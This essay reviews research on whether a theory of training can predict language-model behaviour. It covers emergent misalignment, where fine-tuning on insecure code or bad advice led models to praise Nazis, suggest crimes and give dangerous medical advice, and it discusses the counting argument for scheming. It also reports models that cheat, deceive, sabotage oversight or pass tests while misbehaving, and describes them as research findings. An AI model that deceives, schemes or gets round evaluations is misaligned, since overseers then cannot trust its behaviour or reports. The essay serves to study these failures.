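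No experiment can refute a valid theorem about calibrated models, but later changes to a model can make the theorem less relevant. A model trained to decline half the questions no longer imitates its training text, and a model that looks up a birthday doesn't need to have seen it in training. The theorem still describes the model before these changes.

The effect of improbable answers is the hardest to judge because McCoy and colleagues predicted its direction but not its size. A gap of 38 percentage points supports their prediction, but so would a gap of 2 points. The smaller gap might mean that training on reasoning had changed the premises, or that the objective had never mattered much.

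Defenders of a theory could excuse any failed prediction by claiming afterwards that a premise had changed. Researchers can check that claim by restoring the premise. For example, they could train a current model on new facts stated in only one order, turn off its search tool and require an immediate answer. If the derivation of the reversal curse is right, the model should again be unable to reverse the facts.

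## Misaligned behaviour: explanations after the fact and forecasts in advance

Researchers can derive the reversal curse from the steps of gradient descent, but they have no comparable derivation for misaligned behaviour, in which a model does or recommends things its developers were trying to prevent. They discovered one form, emergent misalignment, unexpectedly in an experiment, and explanations came later. Theorists argued that training might produce another form, scheming, before they had a clear example to study.

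### Insecure code and harmful advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several language models, training the finished models a little further on a small dataset of insecure code (journal version in *Nature*, 2026). Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, describe the dataset as 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The fine-tuned models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

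*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that in control experiments the effect didn't appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code in an educational context, so flawed code alone isn't enough to cause it. But no theory had led Betley's group to the effect. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), they found it by accident.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and extended it to eight other subjects, from health to car maintenance. Wrong answers on any of the subjects made the model broadly misaligned, but right answers didn't. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. In mixed datasets, 25 per cent wrong answers was enough to cause misalignment for health advice, while code required 75 per cent.

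The loss of safety training can't be the main reason fine-tuning makes models misaligned, though it is the simplest explanation. Wang and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, and this version became about as misaligned as the ordinary one.

### A feature for a harmful persona

Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a set of 2.1 million. Each feature is a direction, or pattern of activity. Researchers can steer the model by adding a feature to the layer's activity or subtracting it while the model writes.

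The researchers picked the 1,000 features that had become most active after fine-tuning on wrong answers, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most. The strongest of these responded mainly to toxic speech by morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better (question 4). Its activity also separated all the misaligned models in the main comparison from the aligned ones.

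Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters, some of them malicious, from its original training text. Malicious characters are more likely to give bad answers, so making the model more like them lowers the loss when it is fine-tuned on such answers. The model then shows their other behaviour too.

A Bayesian calculation, like the one for in-context learning, shows how this might work. Suppose the model initially gives a 99 per cent probability to being a helpful programmer, who writes insecure code 10 per cent of the time, and 1 per cent to being a malicious one, who does so 90 per cent of the time. One insecure answer raises the probability of malice to 8 per cent, two to 45 per cent, and three to 88 per cent. But if the user has asked for insecure code for a class, a helpful programmer would write it too, so the answer is no evidence of malice, which fits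 the result of the educational control.

However, a careless programmer would also write insecure code. If the model initially assigns carelessness five times the probability of malice, and careless programmers write insecure code as often as malicious ones, carelessness stays five times as likely after any number of examples. To derive malice, a theorist would need to know, without looking at the results of fine-tuning (question 2), which characters the model can imitate and how probable each one is. Without that information, the persona account is compatible with the misalignment but doesn't imply it.

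Other experiments give the account mixed support. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before answering, by rewarding it for wrong answers. It became misaligned too, and its reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. Since a reward is one number per answer, they suspect that the training draws on something already in the model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) changed the text about AI in models' original training data. All four models still became misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful data, including one trained on extra text about well-behaved AI. This is evidence against the idea that models copy bad behaviour from stories about AI. But the toxic persona feature responds to dubious characters in general, and most of those characters presumably remained in the training data after the text about AI was changed.

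### One direction or several?

Also in 2025, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues proposed that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets develop the same direction of misalignment. They extracted a direction from each model by comparing averages of its activity, then compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Li and colleagues report that most similarities were above 0.8.

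Li's group repeated the comparison with more varied data. In Olmo, an open model with 32 billion weights, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. The group then removed a direction from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice and measured the model's misalignment again.

| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
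|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The medical model's own | 1.30% |
| The one from the insecure-code model | 15.28% |

If the two models shared a direction of misalignment, removing either version of it should have reduced the misalignment. The direction therefore seems to be common to datasets of bad advice rather than a general cause of misalignment.

The format of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, the code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average as the advice versions. The persona account doesn't obviously predict this, because the content is equally malicious in both formats.

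Li and colleagues explain misalignment as spreading from the training data to similar prompts. For 822 prompts, they measured how far the original model's activity on each prompt was from its average activity on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, answers to nearby prompts tended to be more harmful than answers to distant ones. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

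This correlation is less impressive than it looks. Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the noise, and chose the layer that worked best for each model, though many other layers showed the same pattern. The distances also depend only on the prompts, and Wang and colleagues' secure and insecure datasets contained the same requests. The measure would therefore give both datasets the same distances, although only the insecure one causes misalignment. So it may predict where misalignment will show up, but not whether a dataset will cause it.

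Li and colleagues also use the distances to argue against the persona account. They told the original models to act evil and found an average correlation of only −0.08, compared with −0.75 for the fine-tuned versions. But the individual correlations for the instructed models ranged from −0.66 to 0.69, and Olmo's was about the same whether the researchers instructed the model or fine-tuned it. The experiment makes a complete switch to an evil character unlikely, but the toxic persona feature might still become more active on prompts that resemble the training data.

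### What a derivation would need

Wang's and Soligo's groups found parts of a trained model that control its misalignment. Their findings are valuable, as the discovery of the trigonometric circuit was for grokking, but they don't explain why training strengthened those parts. A derivation would have to start from the original model, the data and the learning rule, and show that training strengthens a general tendency to do harm rather than a narrow habit of writing insecure code.

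Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026, as Li and colleagues report, that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) cites a related result by Kaczér and colleagues, who tried several ways to keep misalignment narrow during training and found that none worked perfectly. These results suggest an inductive bias towards the general solution. But researchers observed this bias in training, so a derivation would still have to explain it.

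*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) uses training dynamics to explain why fine-tuning on harmless data, such as mathematics problems, can make a model less safe. At first, the gradient hardly affects the directions in weight space that matter for safety. The curvature of the loss then bends the training path into those directions.

A loss with two weights, (1 − x − xy)², shows how this can happen. Suppose x helps with the new task and y matters for safety. At x = 0 and y = 0, the gradient is −2 for x and 0 for y, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves x to 0.2 and leaves y unchanged. The gradient for y is now −0.32, so the next step moves y to 0.032. Someone who checked only the first gradient might have concluded that training would not change y.

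This theory comes closer to a derivation than the persona account does, but it explains a different behaviour, which is how safety training can erode. Emergent misalignment also occurs in a model without safety training. To cover it, the theory would also have to explain why training on insecure code makes a model recommend crimes and training on secure code doesn't.

### Forecasts from the training data

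Several groups have tried to predict misalignment before training without deriving it from theory. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collects over 5,000 forecasting questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery and deception. Each question asks whether fine-tuning one of the models on one of the datasets will noticeably increase one kind of failure.

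The forecaster combines four numbers. Two are scores from a language model, which reads the dataset and rates how strongly it encourages the failure in question and how strongly it encourages misbehaviour in general. The other two are how often the failure occurred in earlier experiments and how often the model under study already showed it. A simple statistical formula, fitted to past results, turns these numbers into a probability.

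The researchers tested the forecaster on new datasets and on five models stronger than any it had been fitted to. Given one case where the failure increased and one where it didn't, the forecaster assigned a higher probability to the case with the increase about 80 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and leading language models given only a prompt scored between 48 and 65 per cent.

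These forecasts do well on question 3, since they concerned models and data not used in the fitting. But the forecaster relies almost entirely on the score for misbehaviour in general, and Chen and colleagues don't derive that score's importance from the training process. They also measured failures with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from real chat data, models did better on those questions in most cases, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

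Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict the effects of training on data that look harmless. They averaged a model's internal activity over the training examples, added a multiple of this average to its activity while it answered test questions, and used the answers as a forecast. The table shows how often one model named a particular favourite, such as pandas when asked about animals.

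| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast got the direction right in three cases but badly underestimated the change for Reagan, and it got the direction wrong for New York. The researchers also tried a range of multiples and reported the one that gave the best result, which makes the multiple a free parameter (question 2). For secure and insecure code, the method forecast almost identical rates of unsafe answers, 45.05 and 44.85 per cent. The actual rates were 47.85 and 45.40 per cent. Insecure code therefore didn't have its usual effect here, so the experiment can't show whether the method would have predicted that effect.

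Any forecast based on a whole dataset also has to account for large differences between examples. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* estimated how much each training example contributes to misalignment. Training on one 5 per cent subset of the harmful data produced misalignment rates of up to 60 per cent, while a different 5 per cent produced only 20 per cent. A theory would therefore have to explain much that a label such as "bad medical advice" leaves out.

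### The counting argument for scheming

Scheming means behaving well in training in order to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers how likely this is in future models that pursue goals and understand that they are in training. He gives a probability of about 25 per cent to one version of this scenario, in which standard training methods produce a model somewhat better than humans. His case rests partly on a counting argument.

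Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. To do well without scheming, the model needs a fairly specific goal, such as collecting coins, collecting something that nearly always appears with coins, or getting the reward itself. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as making as many paperclips or staples as possible. If behaving well now helps it gain power later, any of these goals gives it a reason to collect coins. Many more goals therefore lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour, so training will probably produce a schemer.

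The post *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general form of a counting argument, which is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X, "absent any strong reason to expect Ys". The disagreement is mostly about whether such a reason exists.

Carlsmith has doubts about this "strict" version, because training may favour one class of models over another. He compares this to predicting where Bob will eat when there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, since Bob may prefer Mexican food. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, which holds that because there are many ways to become a schemer, the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a reason to rule it out. He calls this version unprincipled and informal.

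### The same argument applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. Far more functions overfit than generalise, so by this reasoning training should produce one that overfits.

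In one example, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get every training example right is 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008, which has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions are useless on new sums, but the trained network generalised.

Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but do badly on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to behave this way, and found them close to the networks that ordinary training finds. As with random labels, a network that can overfit won't necessarily do so.

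Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. The answer depends on how one divides the possibilities. If the options are "schemer" and "not a schemer", each gets one half, but if the options are individual goals, schemers get nearly all the probability. They reject the hazy version for the same reason, since expecting overfitting was just as natural before networks turned out to generalise.

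One possible reply is that engineers had to invent techniques to prevent overfitting, and nobody yet has an equivalent for scheming. This is somewhat persuasive, but regularisers improved generalisation only modestly in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, so much of the tendency to generalise must come from something else.

### How readily training finds a goal

A better reply is that one should weight each solution by how readily training finds it, instead of counting them all equally. Carlsmith notes that a space of goals needs a measure, not a count. The argument then becomes

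odds of a schemer = (schemers ÷ non-schemers) × (average chance of finding a given schemer ÷ average chance of finding a given non-schemer)

The ratio of possible schemers to non-schemers barely constrains the probability that training produces a schemer. Suppose there are 1,000 possible schemers for every non-schemer. If training is 10,000 times less likely to find a given schemer than a given non-schemer, the odds of a schemer are 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 per cent. If it is only 100 times less likely, the odds are 10 to 1, a probability of about 91 per cent.

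Carlsmith makes a similar point with a much larger ratio, 2¹⁰⁰ schemers for every non-schemer. If each step of gradient descent can halve the remaining possibilities, 100 steps are enough to overcome this ratio, and large training runs have far more. But the steps must favour non-schemers, and since the argument assumes that both types get a high reward, that preference has to come from a small difference in reward or from inductive bias.

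Researchers can roughly measure the inductive bias towards a function by the volume of weight settings that produce it. In Mingard and colleagues' experiment, this measure largely matched how often SGD found each function. A goal is much harder to identify than a function, because a schemer and a non-schemer may give the same answers throughout training, and the schemer would try to match the non-schemer's answers in a test too.

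Without such a measure, the arguments about inductive bias are speculative on both sides. One argument for scheming is that a schemer can have a simpler goal, which takes up fewer weights. Carlsmith doubts that this matters much. If a model uses 1 per cent of its capacity to represent 10,000 complex concepts, each takes up only a millionth of the total, so replacing "honesty" with something simpler saves almost no capacity. He thinks the extra reasoning that scheming requires probably outweighs this saving.

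Belrose and Pope say that current evidence on inductive bias points against scheming. They argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which could not easily carry out the chains of reasoning that scheming requires. This argument seems less convincing for models that write out their reasoning, because each step can build on the text of earlier ones. They also point out that networks prefer functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a chance to escape. That preference may well make scheming less likely, but we can't tell from this by how much.

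They also deny that a network needs to have a goal beyond the patterns of behaviour that people describe as one. If they are right, counting goals makes little sense. But a forecaster would still need to know how the network behaves in situations unlike its training, which also depends on inductive bias.

### Experiments on deceptive behaviour

Models can learn to deceive without being trained to. Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on programming problems and found that they also became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. But the models scored zero on the group's main test of misalignment. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues in which training that involved similar cheating did lead to emergent misalignment.

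These results show that deception can spread from one task to others, but not that the models were scheming. As Carlsmith points out, a model that cares only about its reward on the current task may also pretend to be aligned. The training in Wang and colleagues' experiment directly encouraged cheating, whereas the counting argument is supposed to apply even when developers reward the right behaviour.

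A model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere isn't necessarily scheming either. *Conditional misalignment* examined three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing in harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and adding an instruction that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable. Models treated in these ways can pass the usual tests but still misbehave when a prompt contains cues from the harmful training data. A learned association between the cues and the behaviour is enough to explain this, without assuming that the model is hiding its intentions.

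Good behaviour in tests is equally hard to interpret. If a schemer would pass a test 99 per cent of the time and an honest model always would, a pass changes the odds by only 1 per cent. To tell them apart, researchers need a test that the schemer couldn't recognise and in which the two would act differently.

Researchers could start to measure the missing inductive bias in small models. For example, they could train thousands of simple agents to collect coins, each from different random starting weights, and then test each one where collecting coins conflicts with other goals that would have earned the same reward in training. The results would show how often training produces each goal in that setting. But agents this small couldn't scheme, so the frequencies might be quite different in a model that knows it is being trained.

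## Can a theory of training reach what models do?

The dispute over scheming is hard to settle because nobody has a theory of which solutions training tends to find. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues explained why they expect a theory of training to emerge, but said it will be further from models' behaviour than other ways of studying networks. A critic on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, replied that such a theory would leave out most of what people want to know.

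### The case for learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues give five lines of evidence that a theory is emerging, and compare each with a method that worked in physics.

| Line of evidence | Example in deep learning | Example in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with exact solutions | Deep linear networks | The hydrogen atom |
| Limits that simplify | Infinite width | The gas laws |
| Simple empirical laws | Scaling laws, the edge of stability | Boyle's law |
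| Theories of training settings | muP | The number that tells engineers whether flow in a pipe will be turbulent |
| Behaviour shared by different systems | Similar internal representations | Different materials that change phase in the same way |

A deep linear network with only two weights shows what an exact solution looks like. Its output is w₁w₂x, and the product a = w₁w₂ has to reach a target s. If the loss is ½(s − a)², the weights start small and equal, and the steps are tiny, gradient descent gives

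da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The product grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off at s. From a = 0.001, it takes about 1.0 unit of time to get halfway to a target of 4, but 3.5 units to get halfway to a target of 1. With suitable data and starting weights, the training of a larger linear network splits into many equations like this one, one for each pattern in the data, so the network learns the strongest patterns first. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complex ones, but theorists can solve only a few special cases of these networks.

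Simon and colleagues want the finished theory to make quantitative predictions from first principles and to be useful, for example by reducing the need to tune training settings. They accept that extending the theory to large language models will take a long time, and in the meantime hope for "local theories" of individual parts of training. One such theory explains why doubling both the learning rate and the batch size, while halving the number of steps, leaves the path of plain stochastic gradient descent nearly unchanged.

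Much of the programme relies on the Discretization Hypothesis, that a real network roughly approximates an infinite one, much as a grid of points approximates a smooth surface. Its proponents say that a general benefit of finite size that can't be had in any other way would refute it. Kosson and colleagues found that muP's premise soon fails in real training, which shows that theorists can choose the wrong limit but doesn't refute the hypothesis.

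Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability (which reverse-engineers trained networks) to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They place interpretability between the other two, and say that their theory will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself.

### The review and the partial retraction

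The critic, who posts as LawrenceC, wrote in *Quick Paper Review* (2026) that Simon and colleagues argued more convincingly that a theory will exist than that it will be broad or useful. He had three main complaints. The field has mostly retrodicted known results. It has few applications, and engineers could have found the main one, muP, without much theory. And it doesn't try to work out which algorithm a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit a model.

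The complaint about retrodiction is fair for some of the evidence. For instance, researchers noticed that by the end of training a classifier's last hidden layer gathers each class into a tight cluster, with the cluster centres equally far apart, and theorists derived this arrangement afterwards. The complaint is less fair to the central flow's predictions of the path the weights take.

The theory's usefulness is harder to judge. LawrenceC reports, based on his conversations with engineers, that academic theories of this kind haven't helped in practice with language models. In an interview published by Imbue, a company that supports the research, Simon says muP was used a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5 and has since become part of how people think about scaling up. Neither gives figures, and companies rarely publish their training methods in enough detail to check either claim.

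A few days later LawrenceC published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had seen muP as the achievement of one brilliant person, Greg Yang, whose Tensor Programs framework produced it. After more reading, he came to see it as part of a longer tradition called mean-field theory, which describes a large population of units by its overall distribution instead of tracking each one. One group had calculated how signals pass through deep networks with random weights, layer by layer. Others had described how the units of a two-layer network change during training. Yang's theorems extended both lines of work to the training of deep networks. LawrenceC now credits the tradition with cumulative progress and with predictions confirmed in practice.

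He still thinks it "far from established" that a theory will explain why networks trained by gradient descent generalise, why some architectures work better than others, or which features a network learns. He thinks the mean-field work does not solve the puzzles raised by Zhang and colleagues' experiments with random labels or by Nagarajan and Kolter. He also did not withdraw his complaint about learned algorithms, which matters most for predicting behaviour.

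### From known rules to behaviour

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson distinguished two claims that people often confuse: that everything obeys a few fundamental laws, and that someone who knew those laws could reconstruct the rest of the world from them. He thought nearly all working scientists accept the first, but he denied that the second follows from it. He argued that large collections of particles have new properties at each level of complexity, and that understanding these properties takes research as fundamental as any other.

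In deep learning the first claim needs no defence, because the training program contains the rules. People disagree only about the second. Simon and colleagues don't claim that physics alone will be enough, and they want researchers to work at every level. In the Imbue interview, Simon says it would be very difficult to explain cognition from quantum physics alone, but impossible to explain why neurons fire without atomic physics. This is a good reason to study the lower level, but it doesn't show that anyone can explain the higher level from it.

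Zhu and colleagues derived one behaviour, the reversal curse, from the gradient. But that behaviour is easy to state in terms of weights, since it concerns whether training on "A is B" raises the score of A after B. It is much harder to say in those terms what makes advice harmful. Simon and colleagues give a simpler example of this difficulty in noting that nobody can write down a formula that uses pixel values to distinguish cats from dogs, which is why people train networks to do it.

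Sceptics should change their minds if theorists could predict, before any fine-tuning, which of several datasets would make a given model broadly misaligned. The forecast would have to come from the training dynamics, unlike Chen and colleagues' forecasts, which relied on a formula fitted to earlier results. The optimists' case would be weaker if models with the same loss curves, sharpness and other aggregate statistics behaved very differently on unfamiliar prompts, because a theory could then describe those statistics accurately without predicting behaviour.

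### Is the missing piece a theory of data?

A commenter on the review argues instead that the theory's weak connection to the best language models suggests that the complexity is in the data. A crude theory of learning might fail only because it needed more work, but the commenter considers this one already sophisticated.

The commenter compares this with physics, where almost any collection of molecules at low density behaves like a gas, but the force needed to break a piece of metal depends on the particular piece. The successes of deep learning theory so far are like the gas result, in that they don't depend on the details of a particular system. A similar finding about the brain is that each firing neuron must set off about one other on average, because otherwise activity would die out or grow into a seizure. This is true of any working brain, so we learn little from it about what a particular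 brain is thinking.

The commenter also argues from the no-free-lunch theorem that a language model's success must reflect something its training text and new tasks have in common. Nobody can yet describe this common structure precisely. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but there is no principled way to calculate this from the three tasks' loss functions.

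LawrenceC gave three replies. First, the theory of 2016 was also sophisticated and failed, and the random-label experiment had already shown that a theory of generalisation must take account of what the network is asked to learn, so the failures of newer theory add little new evidence. Second, the sophistication was often unnecessary. Simple toy models of superposition led to sparse autoencoders, and at least one leading AI company uses versions of these in production. Third, if theories of learning haven't been useful, it isn't clear why a theory of data would be, or why there must be an adequate explanation at all. He added that the no-free-lunch theorem applies just as much to the learner, since a rock won't generalise however much data it gets.

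He is right about the theorem, which doesn't show whether the learner or the data is harder to understand. In experiments, changing either one can change what a model learns. Zhang and colleagues' networks generalised or memorised depending on the labels, and Zhong and colleagues' learned the Clock or the Pizza depending on the form of attention. Simon and colleagues answer that we need a theory of each, which seems correct. The commenter may still be right that the theory of data is further behind. Simon and colleagues list it as an open problem, and ask whether a small set of statistics contains most of what a model learns from.

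The example of Ruby and Python suggests a test. Suppose a measure of task similarity, computed only from the data, predicted how much training on one task helps with another. If the predictions held for several architectures and optimisers, that would answer LawrenceC's third point and strongly support the commenter. If changing the architecture changed which tasks helped each other, the data alone couldn't explain the effect. Predicted scaling exponents could be tested in a similar way.

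### Do similar representations point to a simple explanation?

A network's representation of an input is the pattern of activity the input produces in its hidden layers. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that networks with different architectures, data or objectives often end up with similar representations. In the best-known study, from 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues found that as language models improve, their representations become more like those of vision models. Outputs can converge too. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into images, produced nearly identical pictures from the same noise even with different architectures.

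Simon and colleagues find this encouraging because a behaviour common to many systems should depend mainly on what those systems share. A theorist could then leave out most of the details of any one model.

A lot depends on how one measures similarity, however. Suppose two networks represent a cat, a dog and a lorry as points, at these distances from each other:

| | Cat to dog | Cat to lorry | Dog to lorry |
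|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Network B | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

In both networks, the cat's nearest neighbour is the dog, the dog's is the cat, and the lorry's is the cat. A measure based on nearest neighbours therefore gives a perfect match. But network A puts the lorry far from the animals, while network B hardly separates them, so a measure based on distances would find a large difference. Simon and colleagues, citing 2026 work by Gröger and colleagues, report that the apparent convergence of real models also depends crucially on the measure. They list the choice of measure as an open problem.

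Even a real similarity may explain less than it seems to. Two networks can share a representation but use different algorithms, as the Clock and Pizza networks do. The similarity might also come mostly from the data, as Simon and colleagues say recent evidence suggests, and that would support the commenter's view more than a theory of training. An explanation of what all models have in common also wouldn't explain why one model gives harmful advice and another doesn't.

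The argument from universality would be much stronger if the similarity appeared under several measures and had practical consequences. For example, researchers could find a direction in one model that controls a behaviour, translate it into another model using only unrelated inputs, and check whether it controls the same behaviour there. If this usually failed between models that score as very similar, the scores would be a poor reason to expect a simple theory of behaviour.

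### Interpretability as the middle level

LawrenceC's complaint that learning mechanics doesn't identify algorithms would matter less if interpretability could identify them. Theorists of training would then only have to explain why those algorithms develop, and wouldn't need to derive behaviour directly from the weights.

Simon and colleagues expect interpretability research and a theory of training to help each other. Interpretability researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in a network's activity, sits in particular parts of the network, and is active for only a few inputs, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. A theory of training might show when these assumptions hold. In return, interpretability gives theorists specific things to explain. But Simon and colleagues describe interpretability as still largely qualitative, and its researchers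 have no agreed formal definition of a feature.

So far, theorists have connected training to a known mechanism only in small or simplified networks. Modular addition comes closest to a complete case, because researchers know the algorithm and the results about margins may partly explain why training finds it. Even there, nobody can calculate from the set-up when the algorithm will come to determine the network's output. Muşat and colleagues' derivation for induction heads covers only a modified transformer on a minimal task. In both cases, interpretability researchers found the mechanism before theorists connected it to training.

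Researchers have connected some mechanisms in large models, such as GPT-4o's toxic persona feature, to behaviour but not to training. Function-vector heads would be a good mechanism to try to connect to both, because Yin and Steinhardt have already shown that they matter for learning from examples in the prompt. Theorists could try to derive from the training text and the architecture when these heads should appear, and which change to the text would prevent them. If the heads then appeared when predicted in an ordinary language model, but not in a second model trained on the altered text, sceptics would have to take the programme much more seriously. A failed forecast would show only that this theory was wrong. It would be worse for the programme if most behaviours of large models depended on so many overlapping parts that nobody could isolate a mechanism, because theorists would then have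 no mechanism to derive from training and use to explain behaviour.
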